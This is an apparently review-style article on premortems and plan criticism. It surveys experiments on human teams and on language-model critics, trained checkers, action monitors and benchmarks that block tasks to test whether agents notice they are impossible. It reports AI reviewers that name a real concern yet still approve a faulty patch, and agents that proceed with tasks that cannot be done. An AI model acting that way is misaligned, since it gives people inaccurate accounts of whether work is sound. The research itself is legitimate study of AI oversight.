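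In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff reported a related effect, that people who know how an event turned out overestimate how predictable it was. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the study, two of which failed. Because these studies concern how likely an outcome seems, they are at most indirect evidence about how many reasons people can find for it.

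### Confidence falls

The best-known test of the premortem is by Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), and is described by Collins and Dickinson (2018) in *Team Performance and Reducing Risk*. In the test, 178 university students assessed a plan for responding to an H1N1 flu epidemic. Some did a premortem, while others listed pros and cons, listed only cons, wrote a critique, or served as a control group. The premortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing only cons or listing pros and cons. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence also recovered most in the premortem group.

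Lower confidence is an improvement only if the plan is worse than people thought. An exercise that lowers confidence equally in sound and faulty plans will lead people to reject more of both, without making them better at telling the two apart. Testing whether the exercise improves their judgement would take a mixture of sound and faulty plans, but the students assessed only one plan. The recovery in confidence is just as hard to interpret, because a team may feel better whether it has fixed the real problem or only imaginary ones.

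Veinott and colleagues credited the effect to treating the outcome as certain and concentrating on failure. In a 2020 poster, *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott showed 53 students an email about a possible security breach, which gave them five days to change their passwords or lose access to the university network. The students rated their confidence that this plan would succeed. They then imagined that it had completely failed (the premortem), imagined that it had completely succeeded, or did a filler task, and rated their confidence again. Only the premortem group differed from the filler group. An imagined success is as certain as an imagined failure, so certainty alone can't explain the drop in confidence.

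Keysor and colleagues also had 43 students do a premortem either alone or with group discussion, and found no significant difference in confidence or in how well the students thought they understood the plan. This fits the search explanation better than the permission one. But the sample was small, and the students had little to fear from criticising a password deadline.

The largest set of experiments is less encouraging. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports on 2,345 participants across three preregistered studies and a pilot. Participants predicted basketball playoffs or fantasy football results, set themselves a health goal, or estimated how many anagrams they would solve. Some then did a premortem, in which they imagined a bad result and gave at least two reasons for it. Others imagined a good result, imagined a result without being told whether it was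 good or bad, or did no exercise. The premortem reduced confidence, especially compared with imagining success. It also led people to blame more of the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck. It did not affect whether they acted to improve their results, for example by doing research or revising a prediction.

These participants were judging their own prospects, so the shift in blame may be weaker when people review somebody else's plan. Outside causes can also be useful to a reviewer if, unlike "bad luck", they can be checked. For example, somebody can check whether a disk is full before the plan is carried out, even if the planner has no control over it.

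### More reasons, and perhaps better ones

Two experiments with professionals favour the premortem over brainstorming, the usual alternative. Trotman, Simnett and Khalifa (2009), in *Impact of the Type of Audit Team Discussions*, studied how auditors come up with possible frauds. Dickinson reports that they tested 111 auditors from a Big Four accounting firm, and that the premortem produced more risks than brainstorming, and risks of higher quality.

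Gallop, in *How to Catch a Black Swan*, came closer to testing whether the risks were real. The study put 101 experienced programme managers and engineers in teams of four to six. As Collins describes the task, each team was trained in one of the two techniques, then had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. A panel of senior faculty members scored each risk for creativity and plausibility without knowing which technique had produced it. Gallop took the scenario from a historical case, so the panel could also check which teams named the serious problems that the original planners had missed.

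The premortem teams found more risks that scored well on both scales, proposed better changes to the plan, and named more of the problems from the historical case. This is probably the best evidence that premortems find hidden assumptions, because some of the teams' answers could be checked against what actually happened. But the study covered only one case, and 101 people in teams of that size make about 20 teams, roughly ten per technique.

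The premortem's advantage looks less secure when it is compared with another exercise that assumes trouble. Researchers at Michigan Technological University compared it with asking people to imagine the worst case. When 72 people evaluated their own group's plan for an engineering task, the two methods produced similar numbers of solutions and of reasons the plan might go wrong. When 82 people evaluated a complex and unfamiliar plan, the premortem produced more reasons. In both experiments, people gave different kinds of reasons under the two methods, so a team with enough time might benefit from using both.

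EFCOG's data come from actual projects at the Savannah River Site, a nuclear facility in South Carolina. Participants in 39 premortems listed 1,232 risks, an average of 32 per session and a maximum of 60. A session took about three hours. Of the 425 risks that reached the projects' formal registers, 313 (74%) came from premortems and 112 from later reviews, which used checklists to go through each part of the project.

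The premortems missed at least 26% of the risks that the projects considered worth recording. This figure is more informative than the 74%, which is not a detection rate. The premortem came first, so it got the credit for every risk that the later review would also have found. The register also leaves out any risk that both methods missed, and EFCOG did not examine which risks came true. The later reviews found about the same proportion of serious risks as the premortems did, so the risks that the premortems missed were not all minor. EFCOG suggests that the later reviews found them because teams knew more by then, or because the checklists helped.

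Practitioners' accounts are more favourable but harder to use as evidence. An article from the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, describes a couple of dozen reviews of American military concepts between 2002 and 2007, and reports that the reviewers learned something new from a premortem every time. Experts could easily learn something new from any hour of discussion, and the article doesn't compare premortems with another method.

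### Did the plans then do better?

Very few experiments have followed a plan from the premortem to the result. The clearest example is *Premortem light* (2016), a field study in which 48 US Army cadets at Michigan Tech attempted six unfamiliar physical challenges in small teams. Each team used a short premortem before half of the challenges and its usual way of reviewing a plan before the other half, so each team could be compared with itself. With the premortem, the teams made better plans, got stuck on one approach less often and made fewer errors, and the course took no longer overall. A later account that appears to describe the same study gives the number of cadets as 52.

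The cadets carried out the plans they had just criticised. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from watching for trouble rather than from a better plan, and Klein lists this watchfulness as a separate advantage of the exercise. That part of the benefit would disappear if people did the premortem and an AI agent carried out the plan, unless someone gave the agent the list of things to watch for. The challenges were also short, and a team could usually see its errors at once, so the results provide little evidence about failures that appear only later.

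Dickinson describes one other study that followed teams over time, in which Luth, Flinchbaugh and Crawford (2017) used premortems with 187 undergraduates in six classes. The students became better at taking each other's perspectives, and their teams took steps to improve their results. These changes in how the teams worked do not show that the problems they had imagined were real.

Two experiments with related methods measured accuracy directly and got different results. In a study with 43 US Army officers, Freeman and Cohen tested training in how to find hidden assumptions in a reading of a battlefield and judge how reliable those assumptions were. The trained officers gave more accurate arguments about a given assessment than untrained officers. In *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, students reconsidered their diagnoses in a structured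 exercise. They corrected wrong answers and changed right answers to wrong ones at similar rates. The results may differ because the officers learned a skill, while the students only reconsidered their answers using what they already knew.

None of these experiments used a plan written by an AI. Reviewers of such a plan may be less attached to it than a team is to its own work, which should make faults easier to admit. They may also know less about why each step is there. It isn't clear which difference matters more, so the results above are only a rough guide.

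None of them compared short plans with long ones either. If five people write for three minutes each, they have a combined 90 seconds for each step of a ten-step plan and nine seconds for each step of a hundred-step plan. This may overstate the problem, because a premortem starts from the outcome and doesn't require anyone to go through the steps. Someone who imagines that the clinic couldn't find its appointments on Monday can trace the failure back to the phone desk or the wiped server, even though every step was reported as successful. That makes the method better suited to latent failures than to something like a missing command-line option, which a program can find with less effort.

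For long projects, Dickinson proposes a second session, called a midmortem, at the halfway point. The evidence for it consists of comments from 14 executive MBA students. The idea is still sensible, because by then the team knows things it didn't know at the start. The clinic might do better to hold its second session just before step 10, while it still has the old server.

### Devil's advocates and counterplans

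Management researchers were studying organised criticism well before Klein's article. In devil's advocacy, a person or group criticises a plan and its assumptions without having to offer an alternative. In dialectical inquiry, which Mason examined in a well-known 1969 study, a second group builds a rival plan on opposite assumptions, and the two sides debate. A devil's advocate at the clinic might ask what happens if someone writes to the old database during the copy. A dialectical group would assume that bookings never stop, and design a move that copies late bookings across before anyone switches servers. The rival plan takes more work, but it exposes the original plan's assumption that bookings stop during the copy and shows how to do without it.

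Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of earlier experiments found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who did not, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003). In *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, Valacich and Schwenk report that earlier research found both techniques better for groups than relying on an unopposed expert.

Researchers disagree about whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry is better, and their answers seem to depend on how they studied the question. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviewed 52 studies from the fifty years after Mason's. The experiments favoured devil's advocacy, while case studies and field studies in organisations supported dialectical inquiry. Most of the experiments used students, and most of the field studies used working managers. The experiments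 deserve more weight on whether a technique improves judgement at all, because they have comparison groups, which case studies usually lack. But they could easily underrate dialectical inquiry, because building a rival plan takes knowledge of the business, and students working from a written case have little of it.

An appointed critic may also know nothing that the planners don't. De Dreu and Weingart cite an experiment by Schulz-Hardt, Mayer and Frey (2002) in which teams made better decisions when their members disagreed before the discussion than when they agreed. This is probably because people who disagree have often seen different evidence, so they miss different faults. For the clinic's manager, a phone-desk clerk who already thinks the weekend move is a bad idea will probably be more useful than a member of the planning team told to object.

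## Experiments in which language models criticise plans

A language model is a convenient critic to appoint because it faces no penalty for offending a manager, but it may have no information that the planner lacks. Researchers have tested such critics mostly on puzzles with complete written rules, where a validator can check both the plan and the critic's verdict. Because these puzzles contain no hidden assumptions, the results show how well a model applies conditions it has been given. They are much weaker evidence on whether it would identify an assumption that a real plan leaves unstated.

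### The loop

In most of the experiments, a model writes a plan, a critic gives a verdict with reasons, and the model revises the plan using the criticism. This repeats until the critic approves a plan or a fixed number of rounds, usually 10 or 15, is reached. The critic can be the same model in a fresh call, a different model, several calls whose verdicts are combined by vote, or an exact validator such as VAL.

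A miss ends the loop with a faulty plan, while a false alarm throws away a sound plan, and the replacement may be worse. Suppose that each attempt is sound with probability g, independently of the others, and that the critic has miss rate m and false-alarm rate f. If the loop runs until the critic approves something, the final plan is sound with probability

g(1 − f) / [g(1 − f) + (1 − g)m].

This is better than a single attempt only if 1 − f is greater than m, that is, if the critic passes sound plans at a higher rate than faulty ones. With an exact validator, only the planner's ability and the number of rounds limit the result.

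### GPT-4 as its own critic

*Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) tested GPT-4 as both planner and critic on 100 Blocksworld problems, in which a hand moves one block at a time to build given towers. GPT-4 solved 40 problems in a single attempt, 55 when it revised its plans using its own criticism, and 88 when VAL, an automatic plan validator, replaced it as the critic. When GPT-4 was its own critic, it correctly judged 61 of the 100 final plans and approved 38 of the 45 invalid ones.

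The safer conclusion is that GPT-4's approvals were right 59% of the time (54 of 92). The 38 faulty plans it approved give a miss rate of 84%, but this overstates how badly it judged, because the sample left out any faulty plans it had caught and replaced along the way. The loop stopped as soon as GPT-4 approved a plan, so the sample contained only the 92 plans it had approved and eight it was still rejecting when the rounds ran out.

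The same group then measured GPT-4's verdicts separately in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024), using four tasks: Blocksworld, a version of Blocksworld with misleading action names, graph colouring (colour the points of a network so that no two connected points match), and the Game of 24 (combine four numbers to make 24). The success rates below come from 100 problems per task. In the validator column, an exact program reported the model's first error back to it.

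| Task | One attempt | Self-critique | Exact validator | GPT-4's misses | GPT-4's false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 19% | 15% |
| Blocksworld, misleading names | 4% | 0% | 8% | 0.5% | 97% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 7% | 96% |
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 10% | 21% |

Self-critique lowered success on three of the four tasks. In graph colouring, success fell because GPT-4 rejected 96% of correct colourings. It also rejected 93% of incorrect ones, so by the formula above the loop had to do worse than a single attempt. GPT-4's criticisms often mentioned connections that didn't exist.

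Given GPT-4's error rates on ordinary Blocksworld, the formula predicts that the loop would raise success from 40% to 75%, but success reached only 55%, probably because the attempts aren't independent. A model that gets a problem wrong once tends to get it wrong again, and the critic, being the same model, may make the same mistake.

Stechly and colleagues also tested GPT-4 without criticism, asking it the same question up to 15 times and stopping at the first answer the validator accepted. This solved 68% of the Blocksworld problems, so much of the validator's benefit comes from having several attempts and a reliable way to pick one. They concluded that the content of a criticism hardly matters. That fits the results on three of the tasks, but in Blocksworld GPT-4 solved 87% of the problems when told the first step that failed and 60% when told only that its answer was wrong.

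### Exact critics around an inexact planner

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) concluded from these results in *Position* that language models should propose plans but never give them final approval. In their design, called LLM-Modulo, separate programs each check one property of the plan, such as causal order, timing or resource use. The language model writes the plan, translates it into the format each program needs, and helps people write down the rules. It may also judge style. The plan is finished when it passes every correctness check.

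With VAL as the critic and up to 15 rounds, the success rate reached 82% in Blocksworld and 70% in Logistics, a puzzle about moving packages by truck and plane. The success rate stayed near 10% in a version of Blocksworld with misleading names, because the model seldom proposed a valid plan for VAL to approve. On a travel-planning benchmark, the same design raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's success rate about sixfold, but from only 0.7%.

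In the travel study, the researchers also asked the model which kinds of critic the plan needed. This use of a model seems the most promising for finding hidden assumptions, because a validator can't produce its own list of things to check. For the clinic, a model might suggest checks for disk space and for anything that writes to the old database, and a program could then run both.

*Soteria* (2026), a later experiment on airline customer-service tasks, suggests that formally verifying a plan may add little if nothing makes the agent obey the rules afterwards. With GPT-5.4-mini, verification raised success from 44% to 46% and reduced rule violations from 13 to 10. With a Gemini model, success stayed at 32% and violations fell from 27 to 24. The researchers then split the plans into smaller ones and added a monitor that checked each action as the agent worked. Violations fell to zero, and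 success rose to 60% and 62%, respectively.

### Checking each action in turn

*Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, December 2025) weakened the case against self-critique. In its experiments, self-critique raised the success rate of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 Google model, from 49.8% to 89.3% on Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. The model criticised its own plans for up to ten rounds, and VAL checked only the final plan. The 89.3% result used a vote among five critiques; with a single critique, the success rate was 85.5%.

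The next table compares their results, all with a single critique, with those of Valmeekam and colleagues. To separate the critic's quality from the planner's, the last column gives the improvement from self-critique as a share of the improvement from the exact validator.

| Task | No critic | Self-critique | Exact validator | Share of the validator's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (GPT-4, 2023) | 40% | 55% | 88% | 31% |
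| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8% | 85.5% | 91.5% | 86% |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% | 63% |
| Logistics | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% | 95% |
| Logistics, harder | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% | 70% |
| Mini-Grid | 57.7% | 75.2% | 79.8% | 79% |
| Mini-Grid, harder | 39.7% | 43.5% | 52.3% | 30% |

On the harder logistics problems, with up to four cities and eight packages, success rose only to 32.8%. The main obstacle there was that the model rarely wrote a valid plan, so even a perfect critic would have raised success only to 38.8%. In the harder version of Mini-Grid, where a robot needs keys to get through a set of rooms, the critic itself did badly.

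The main difference from the earlier work was in the instructions. Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 the rules, the problem and the plan, and asked it to verify the plan, but did not specify the form of its answer. Bohnet and colleagues told the model to look up each action's preconditions in the rules, decide whether they hold, and write out the resulting state, which is how a validator checks a plan. They also told it not to skip any steps.

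The researchers then removed parts of the prompt one after another and tested the model on 1,000 Blocksworld problems with three to seven blocks. Without any critique, the model solved about 56% of them.

| Critique prompt | Solved after ten rounds |
|---|---|
| Rules, three-part procedure, eight worked examples, vote of five | 84.6% |
| The same, without the vote | 79.7% |
| Also without the worked examples | 79.5% |
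| Also without the rules | 74.4% |
| "Verify each action", without the procedure | 64.0% |
| A general request to evaluate the plan by reasoning | 57.5% |

With the general request, the same model gained only about one percentage point from self-critique, so the use of a newer model doesn't by itself explain the reversal. GPT-4o also gained from the full procedure, going from 42.8% to 64.2% on the smaller problems. The planner also had more help, with 16 worked examples where GPT-4 had seen one, and a better planner gives the critic more sound plans to approve.

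Voting helped because most of the remaining errors were flawed plans that the critic had accepted. Two votes, with a tie counting as a rejection, did about as well as five (84.5% against 84.6%). Under that rule a single objection blocked a plan, which is sensible when false alarms are rare and it is easy to try again.

Removing the rules lowered the score by only about five points. Blocksworld has been a textbook example for decades, so the model had probably learned its rules in training. It can't have learned the clinic's arrangements that way. When checking the clinic's plan, the three-part procedure would therefore stop at step 5 if someone had listed free disk space as a precondition, and would approve step 3 unless someone had questioned the credentials.

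The method also needs a capable model. Gemma 2 27B, a much smaller model, gained a little in Logistics and nothing in Blocksworld. In *VerifyLLM* (2025), still weaker models, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, wrote plans for household robots and left out an average of 10 or 11 necessary actions per plan, including safety checks and preparatory steps. One way of using a model with 1 billion parameters to check the plans made them worse by adding unnecessary actions and putting steps in the wrong order.

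### Better planners and better checkers

Language models have become much better at writing plans since these experiments began. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested language models and conventional planners on 360 new problems of the kind used in the 2023 planning competition. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 without tools, while the best conventional planner solved 234 with 30 minutes per problem. GPT-5 solved 205, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-3.5 solved none. Some of the models' valid plans had more than 200 steps. When the researchers replaced every name with a random string, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 problems, so familiar words explain little of its success.

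An October 2026 study by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues seems less encouraging, mainly because it used older models. The researchers described tasks in ordinary language and checked every action against formal rules that the models couldn't see. The best of the four models, GPT-4o, solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it wrote a complete plan first, and 40% when it acted step by step through tools. The researchers deliberately left out models trained to reason at length, which Corrêa and colleagues found so strong. The results are therefore a guide to what prompting adds to an ordinary model, but not to what the best models can do.

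Corrêa and colleagues used VAL to check the plans, so their experiment doesn't show how many of its failures Gemini 3.1 Pro would have detected if asked. It failed on 115 problems. There is reason to expect a good planner to be a good checker, because writing 200 valid steps and checking them both require keeping track of what each step changes.

*Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, a 2025 case study, provides more direct evidence. In it, a language model translates a plan into a formal description, and a conventional program gives the verdict. The verdicts were right 95.9% of the time with GPT-5 as the translator and about 52% of the time with GPT-4o. However, some of GPT-5's descriptions passed the formal check without fully matching the plan.

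*Hard2Verify* (2025) reports that models judge the steps of difficult mathematical solutions more reliably than they produce correct ones. This is a low bar, because a checker that approved every step would be right about every correct step and wrong about the rest, so its checking score would equal its solving score. A higher score shows that a model can find some errors, but not that it finds most of them.

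A strong model can also notice a fault and still approve the work. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) examines AI reviews of software patches that looked right but were wrong. In 163 reviews, the reviewer named a specific functional concern but passed the patch, and in 106 it passed the patch without raising a concern. Anyone who recorded only the verdicts would count both groups as the same kind of miss. At the clinic, a critic might approve the plan while remarking that somebody should ask about weekend bookings, so the staff should read the remarks as well as the verdict.

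The same study shows that a false alarm can describe the program's real behaviour. Of the 232 reviews that rejected a patch, 216 included a demonstration, such as an input and the output it produced. Most of the false alarms objected to behaviour that the official fix also has. In those cases, the reviewer had described the program correctly but applied a stricter standard than its maintainers did.

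So newer models are probably better at checking a plan against conditions they can read. The puzzles can't show whether the models are also better at finding missing conditions.

### Prompts modelled on the premortem

Three recent methods have a model consider what could go wrong before it acts or answers. *PreFlect* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) has a model compare each plan with a list of past planning errors. *InvThink* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) has a model list possible harms and their consequences before it answers. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate model, PAWM, trained to warn an agent just before it takes an action that is likely to fail.

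| Method | Model | What the test measured | Baseline | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreFlect | GPT-4.1 | Correct final answers to research questions | 46.1% | 58.2% |
| InvThink, prompt only | Qwen-3-8B | Harmfulness of answers, from 1 to 5 | 3.12 | 2.02 |
| PAWM | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Simulated science tasks completed | 54.6% | 78.9% |
| PAWM | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Website tasks completed | 72.7% | 80.4% |

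Only PreFlect criticises a whole plan before the agent starts. To build its list of errors, the researchers ran an agent three times on each practice task, selected the tasks with both successes and failures, and had a model explain the difference. This produced three kinds of error: failing to check an answer against every condition in the question, choosing a tool that can't do the job, and reading sources too superficially.

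The test used GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web searches and work with files. The gain of 12 percentage points amounts to 20 more correct answers. Much of the gain came from the list of past errors. Without it, the score was 50.3%, about the same as for two older methods of self-criticism. Without the option to make a new plan midway, the score was 51.5%, so criticism before the start added about nine correct answers on its own. It worked best when the agent could also change its plan later.

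The score counts correct answers, so it doesn't show whether the criticisms were right. PreFlect found fault with 74% of the plans it reviewed. The same agent without PreFlect answered 46% of the questions correctly, which suggests that many of the rejected plans would have worked. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the 74% includes plans the agent made midway through a task.

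InvThink has the word "premortem" in its subtitle, but its tests concern harmful answers, including bad professional advice in medicine, finance and law. A model can give safer advice without getting better at noticing that a server in a plan is too small. Kim and colleagues also compared training on harm-first reasoning with training on ordinary forward reasoning, and attributed the best balance between safety and helpfulness to a later stage of training, not to the direction of the reasoning. This is a reason to doubt the search explanation of the premortem, at least for models, because that explanation depends on starting from the failure.

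PAWM had the largest gain. Before the last stage of its training, its warnings raised success on the science tasks from 54.6% to 71.4%. The simplest alternative, showing the agent a record of a similar task it had already solved, raised success to 70.2%, and advice from a trained model before the agent started raised it to 69.2%. Most of these improvements seem to come from knowledge of how the environment behaves, since three quite different ways of supplying it did about equally well. The last stage of training rewarded PAWM when the agent completed its task, and brought success to 78.9%.

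For the clinic, this suggests giving a critic the notes from the last server move before trying to improve the wording of its prompt. If patients got their reminders twice then, the notes may well include that.

### Critics trained to find faults

Training a critic requires examples of known faults. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI obtained them by having contractors insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT. The contractors explained each bug as if they had caught it in a review, and were asked to check that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used the rankings to train a model called CriticGPT.

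CriticGPT caught more of the planted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about fifty minutes on each piece of code. ChatGPT without the special training also caught more than the reviewers did. The researchers estimate that matching CriticGPT's detection rate by making the underlying model larger would take about 30 times as much computing in its initial training. For naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.

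A model that writes longer critiques of code catches more real bugs but also reports more that don't exist. McAleese and colleagues made this trade-off adjustable for their critic model, CriticGPT. Their program generates 28 candidate critiques and scores each one for quality, with a bonus for every passage of code criticised. A larger bonus favours longer critiques. People who worked with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones, mostly because they deleted some of its comments.

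All the code in both test sets had a known bug, so the study can show how often critiques of faulty code include an invented problem, but not how often CriticGPT would reject sound code. The rate of wrongly rejecting sound code matters more when the plan being checked is probably sound.

PAWM's training shows the trade-off more clearly, because the researchers varied how often it gave warnings. Most steps in their training records needed no warning. A version trained on the unaltered records warned before 3% of actions, and the agent completed 67.2% of the science tasks. With equal numbers of steps that did and didn't need a warning, it warned before 26% of actions and success rose to 72.3%. With twice as many steps that needed a warning as steps that didn't, it warned before 47% and success fell to 69.9%. Differences of two points are close to the variation between runs, but the version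 trained on the unaltered records clearly warned too rarely.

*GNNVerifier* (2026) applies a trained checker directly to plans. It represents a plan as a network of tools and the links between them, and uses detected faults to guide corrections. Its data sets pair every request with a reference plan. Missing tools and wrong links are therefore easy to mark, but if the reference plan also fails to check for enough disk space, the checker can't learn to flag the omission.

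Planted bugs have a similar limit. A contractor can plant a bug by changing a line of code, so an attentive reader can find it there. To plant a hidden assumption, an experimenter has to leave the plan unchanged and alter the conditions in which it would be carried out.

### A second model as the critic

In theory, a critic should be more useful if it doesn't miss the same errors as the planner. Testing this takes care, because a lenient critic will accept many errors whoever made them. *Verification Mirage* (2026) describes a good test, using questions about medical images. Six models answer the questions, and each judges all the wrong answers, including its own. The researchers can then estimate how much more likely a model is to accept an error because it made that error itself, after accounting for how lenient each judge is and how persuasive each model's errors are.

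Using a mixture of models seems to help on questions with short answers. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that choosing among candidate answers by agreement among several different models worked better than relying on a single model's verdict on all seven benchmarks. A panel of three openly available models also beat a majority vote among one model's answers, by 16.7 percentage points on a mathematics competition and by 1.4 points on a broad test of knowledge.

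This method is hard to apply to plans because agreement between plans is harder to recognise than agreement between numerical answers. Two sound plans for moving a database, for example, may have few steps in common. Agreement would also be misleading if every model wrongly assumed that bookings stop when the booking page goes offline.

A critic can also work better when it is trained only to check. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) compares a small model that both solves programming problems and checks the solutions with two models trained from the same base, one for each task. The pair did better. The researchers suggest that doing both tasks strains models of limited capacity, so the advantage may shrink in larger ones.

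*Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) is the most careful test of an adversarial critic. One model writes tests for a program, and a tool plants defects in the program and reports which ones the tests miss. A critic then writes new tests aimed at those defects. The loop caught 105 defects that a single round of test-writing had missed, while still catching every defect that round had caught. Critics from a different model family than the test writer did not do measurably better than critics from the same family.

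An earlier analysis of the same experiment had reported a very large advantage for the other family, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁵, but only because a limit on reply length had cut off the wordier model mid-answer. This kind of error can easily affect a comparison between two critics, and most studies don't check for it. The main result is also less encouraging for plan checking than it first appears, because the critic knew exactly which defects had survived, information that critics of real plans don't have.

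Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues ran the closest test on plans. Before each action, a critic, which was a separate call to the same model, reviewed the agent's proposal and could send it back with a reason. The most common failure, attempting an action whose preconditions were false, occurred in 66% of the solvable episodes with the critic and 67% without it. Rejected proposals used up the agent's allowance of calls, so 15% of episodes ran out of time, compared with 0.6% without the critic. The critic also nearly doubled the number of tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). The study found no sign of a benefit, though with 40 solvable tasks per model it could have missed a modest one.

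The critic in that study read the same history as the agent and had no tools. The agent had a tool for checking the current state, and its instructions advised using it when in doubt, but it used the tool before only 7% of its actions. The researchers attributed most of the failures to actions that a check would have shown to be impossible.

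## Tests in which the task is made impossible on purpose

An experimenter can take a task that a model is able to do and remove or contradict something the task requires. The model should then report that the task is impossible before it acts. Going ahead counts as a miss, and refusing a task it could have done counts as a false alarm. Because the experimenter chose what to change, the results show which kinds of problem the model tends to fail to detect.

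### Four ways to block a task

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of 4,209 planning tasks, some with images or video. The researchers made 400 impossible tasks by blocking each of 100 solvable tasks in four different ways.

- Contradictory constraints: a new condition rules out every method. In one case, the agent may save the user's settings only after a particular service verifies the request, and that service is down.
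- Missing information: the request depends on something the model can't look up, such as words for a Twitter profile that the user mentioned in a phone call.
- Removed tool: the model loses the tools for a necessary action, and the request forbids doing it any other way. In one case, the model has to find an open pizza place on a map without a command for clicking.
- Missing image: the request refers to an image that the researchers have deleted.

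Another model judged whether each reply was a refusal. The table gives refusal rates for five of the twelve models, and the average and range for all twelve.

| Model | Contradictory constraints | Missing information | Removed tool | Missing image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80% | 40% | 75% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65% | 43% | 65% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77% | 65% | 75% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 19% | 16% | 53% |
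| GPT-4o | 78% | 39% | 30% | 64% |
| Average of 12 models | 72% | 33% | 36% | 47% |
| Range of 12 models | 60–80% | 6–65% | 2–75% | 11–89% |

All twelve models refused tasks with contradictory constraints more often than tasks with missing information. They also differed much less on contradictions than on the other three kinds of impossible task. How well a model notices one kind of missing input is a poor predictor of how well it notices another. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of the twelve at noticing missing information and the worst at noticing a missing image.

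Noticing a missing tool also seems to be a separate skill from planning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote correct plans for 64% of the benchmark's ordinary whole-plan tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Flash for 37%. But when a tool was removed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16% of tasks and Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 72%.

These rates may understate the models' ability to detect impossible tasks. The benchmark's standard instructions for whole plans tell the model to assume that the available tools can solve the request. If the impossible tasks came with the same instructions, a model that went ahead was partly following them. Some of the tasks may also be possible. In the pizza case, the model still had commands for typing and pressing keys, and people can often use a map website with only a keyboard.

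### Why absences are harder to notice

A checker can find a contradiction by comparing two statements in the text. To find missing information, it has to work out what the task needs and look for each item, with nothing in the text to prompt the search. Singh and colleagues add that one sentence can hide several kinds of assumption, for example about speed and security. A reader who finds one gap therefore can't tell whether there are more.

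The contradictions in this benchmark were also unusually easy to find. Sun and colleagues had a language model write them and told it to state explicitly that nobody could complete the task without the unavailable tool or data. If the writing model followed those instructions, GPT-5 went ahead with 20 out of 100 tasks even though their text described them as impossible.

The missing-information tasks contain a clue too, because a phrase like "the words I mentioned on the phone" explicitly refers to information the model was not given. An equivalent step in the clinic's plan would be to log in with the password that the manager read out that morning. Most of the plan's real hidden assumptions have no such clue in the text. No step mentions the phone desk, for example, so models would probably detect that problem less often than the 33% average.

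### Impossibilities that follow from the rules

Models can miss that a task is impossible when they have to combine facts from its description to see why. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues made ten unsolvable tasks by slightly changing solvable ones. They removed the only truck in the city where a package had to go, lowered a server's capacity below the load it had to take, or asked for a tower of blocks that rest on each other in a circle. The descriptions contained all the facts needed to see the problem, but the four models, all older ones without training in long reasoning, recognised it in only 32 of 360 attempts.

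Even those successes came mostly from a few tasks. When the models wrote whole plans, 13 of their 22 correct refusals came from a single task, in which a robot's grippers are neither free nor holding anything, so it can never pick up a ball. When the models acted step by step, about nine in ten of their misses ended with an action the rules didn't allow.

Reasoning models have done better, though not always well. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues cite an earlier test in which OpenAI's o1-preview recognised 27% of unsolvable Blocksworld problems. *Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents* (Jobs, Vieira da Silva and colleagues, 2025) reports that a later OpenAI model, o3, recognised all ten of the study's impossible block-stacking scenarios.

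The model o3 succeeded partly because it could submit complete plans to a validator before acting. On the impossible scenarios, o3 made an average of 1.8 attempts at a plan before giving up. Jobs and colleagues also ran each scenario only once, and a model that recognises three in four impossible tasks would get all ten right about 6% of the time.

### Removing a tool that every successful run used

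Removing a tool makes a task impossible only if nothing else can do the same job. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, describe FeasiGen, a method for choosing which tools to remove. They ran three models on tasks with a fixed list of tools and kept the tasks that all three solved. For each of these tasks, FeasiGen removes the tools that all three models used. For example, if one model bought a ticket using a search tool and a payment tool, and the other two used a calendar and the payment tool, FeasiGen would remove the payment tool.

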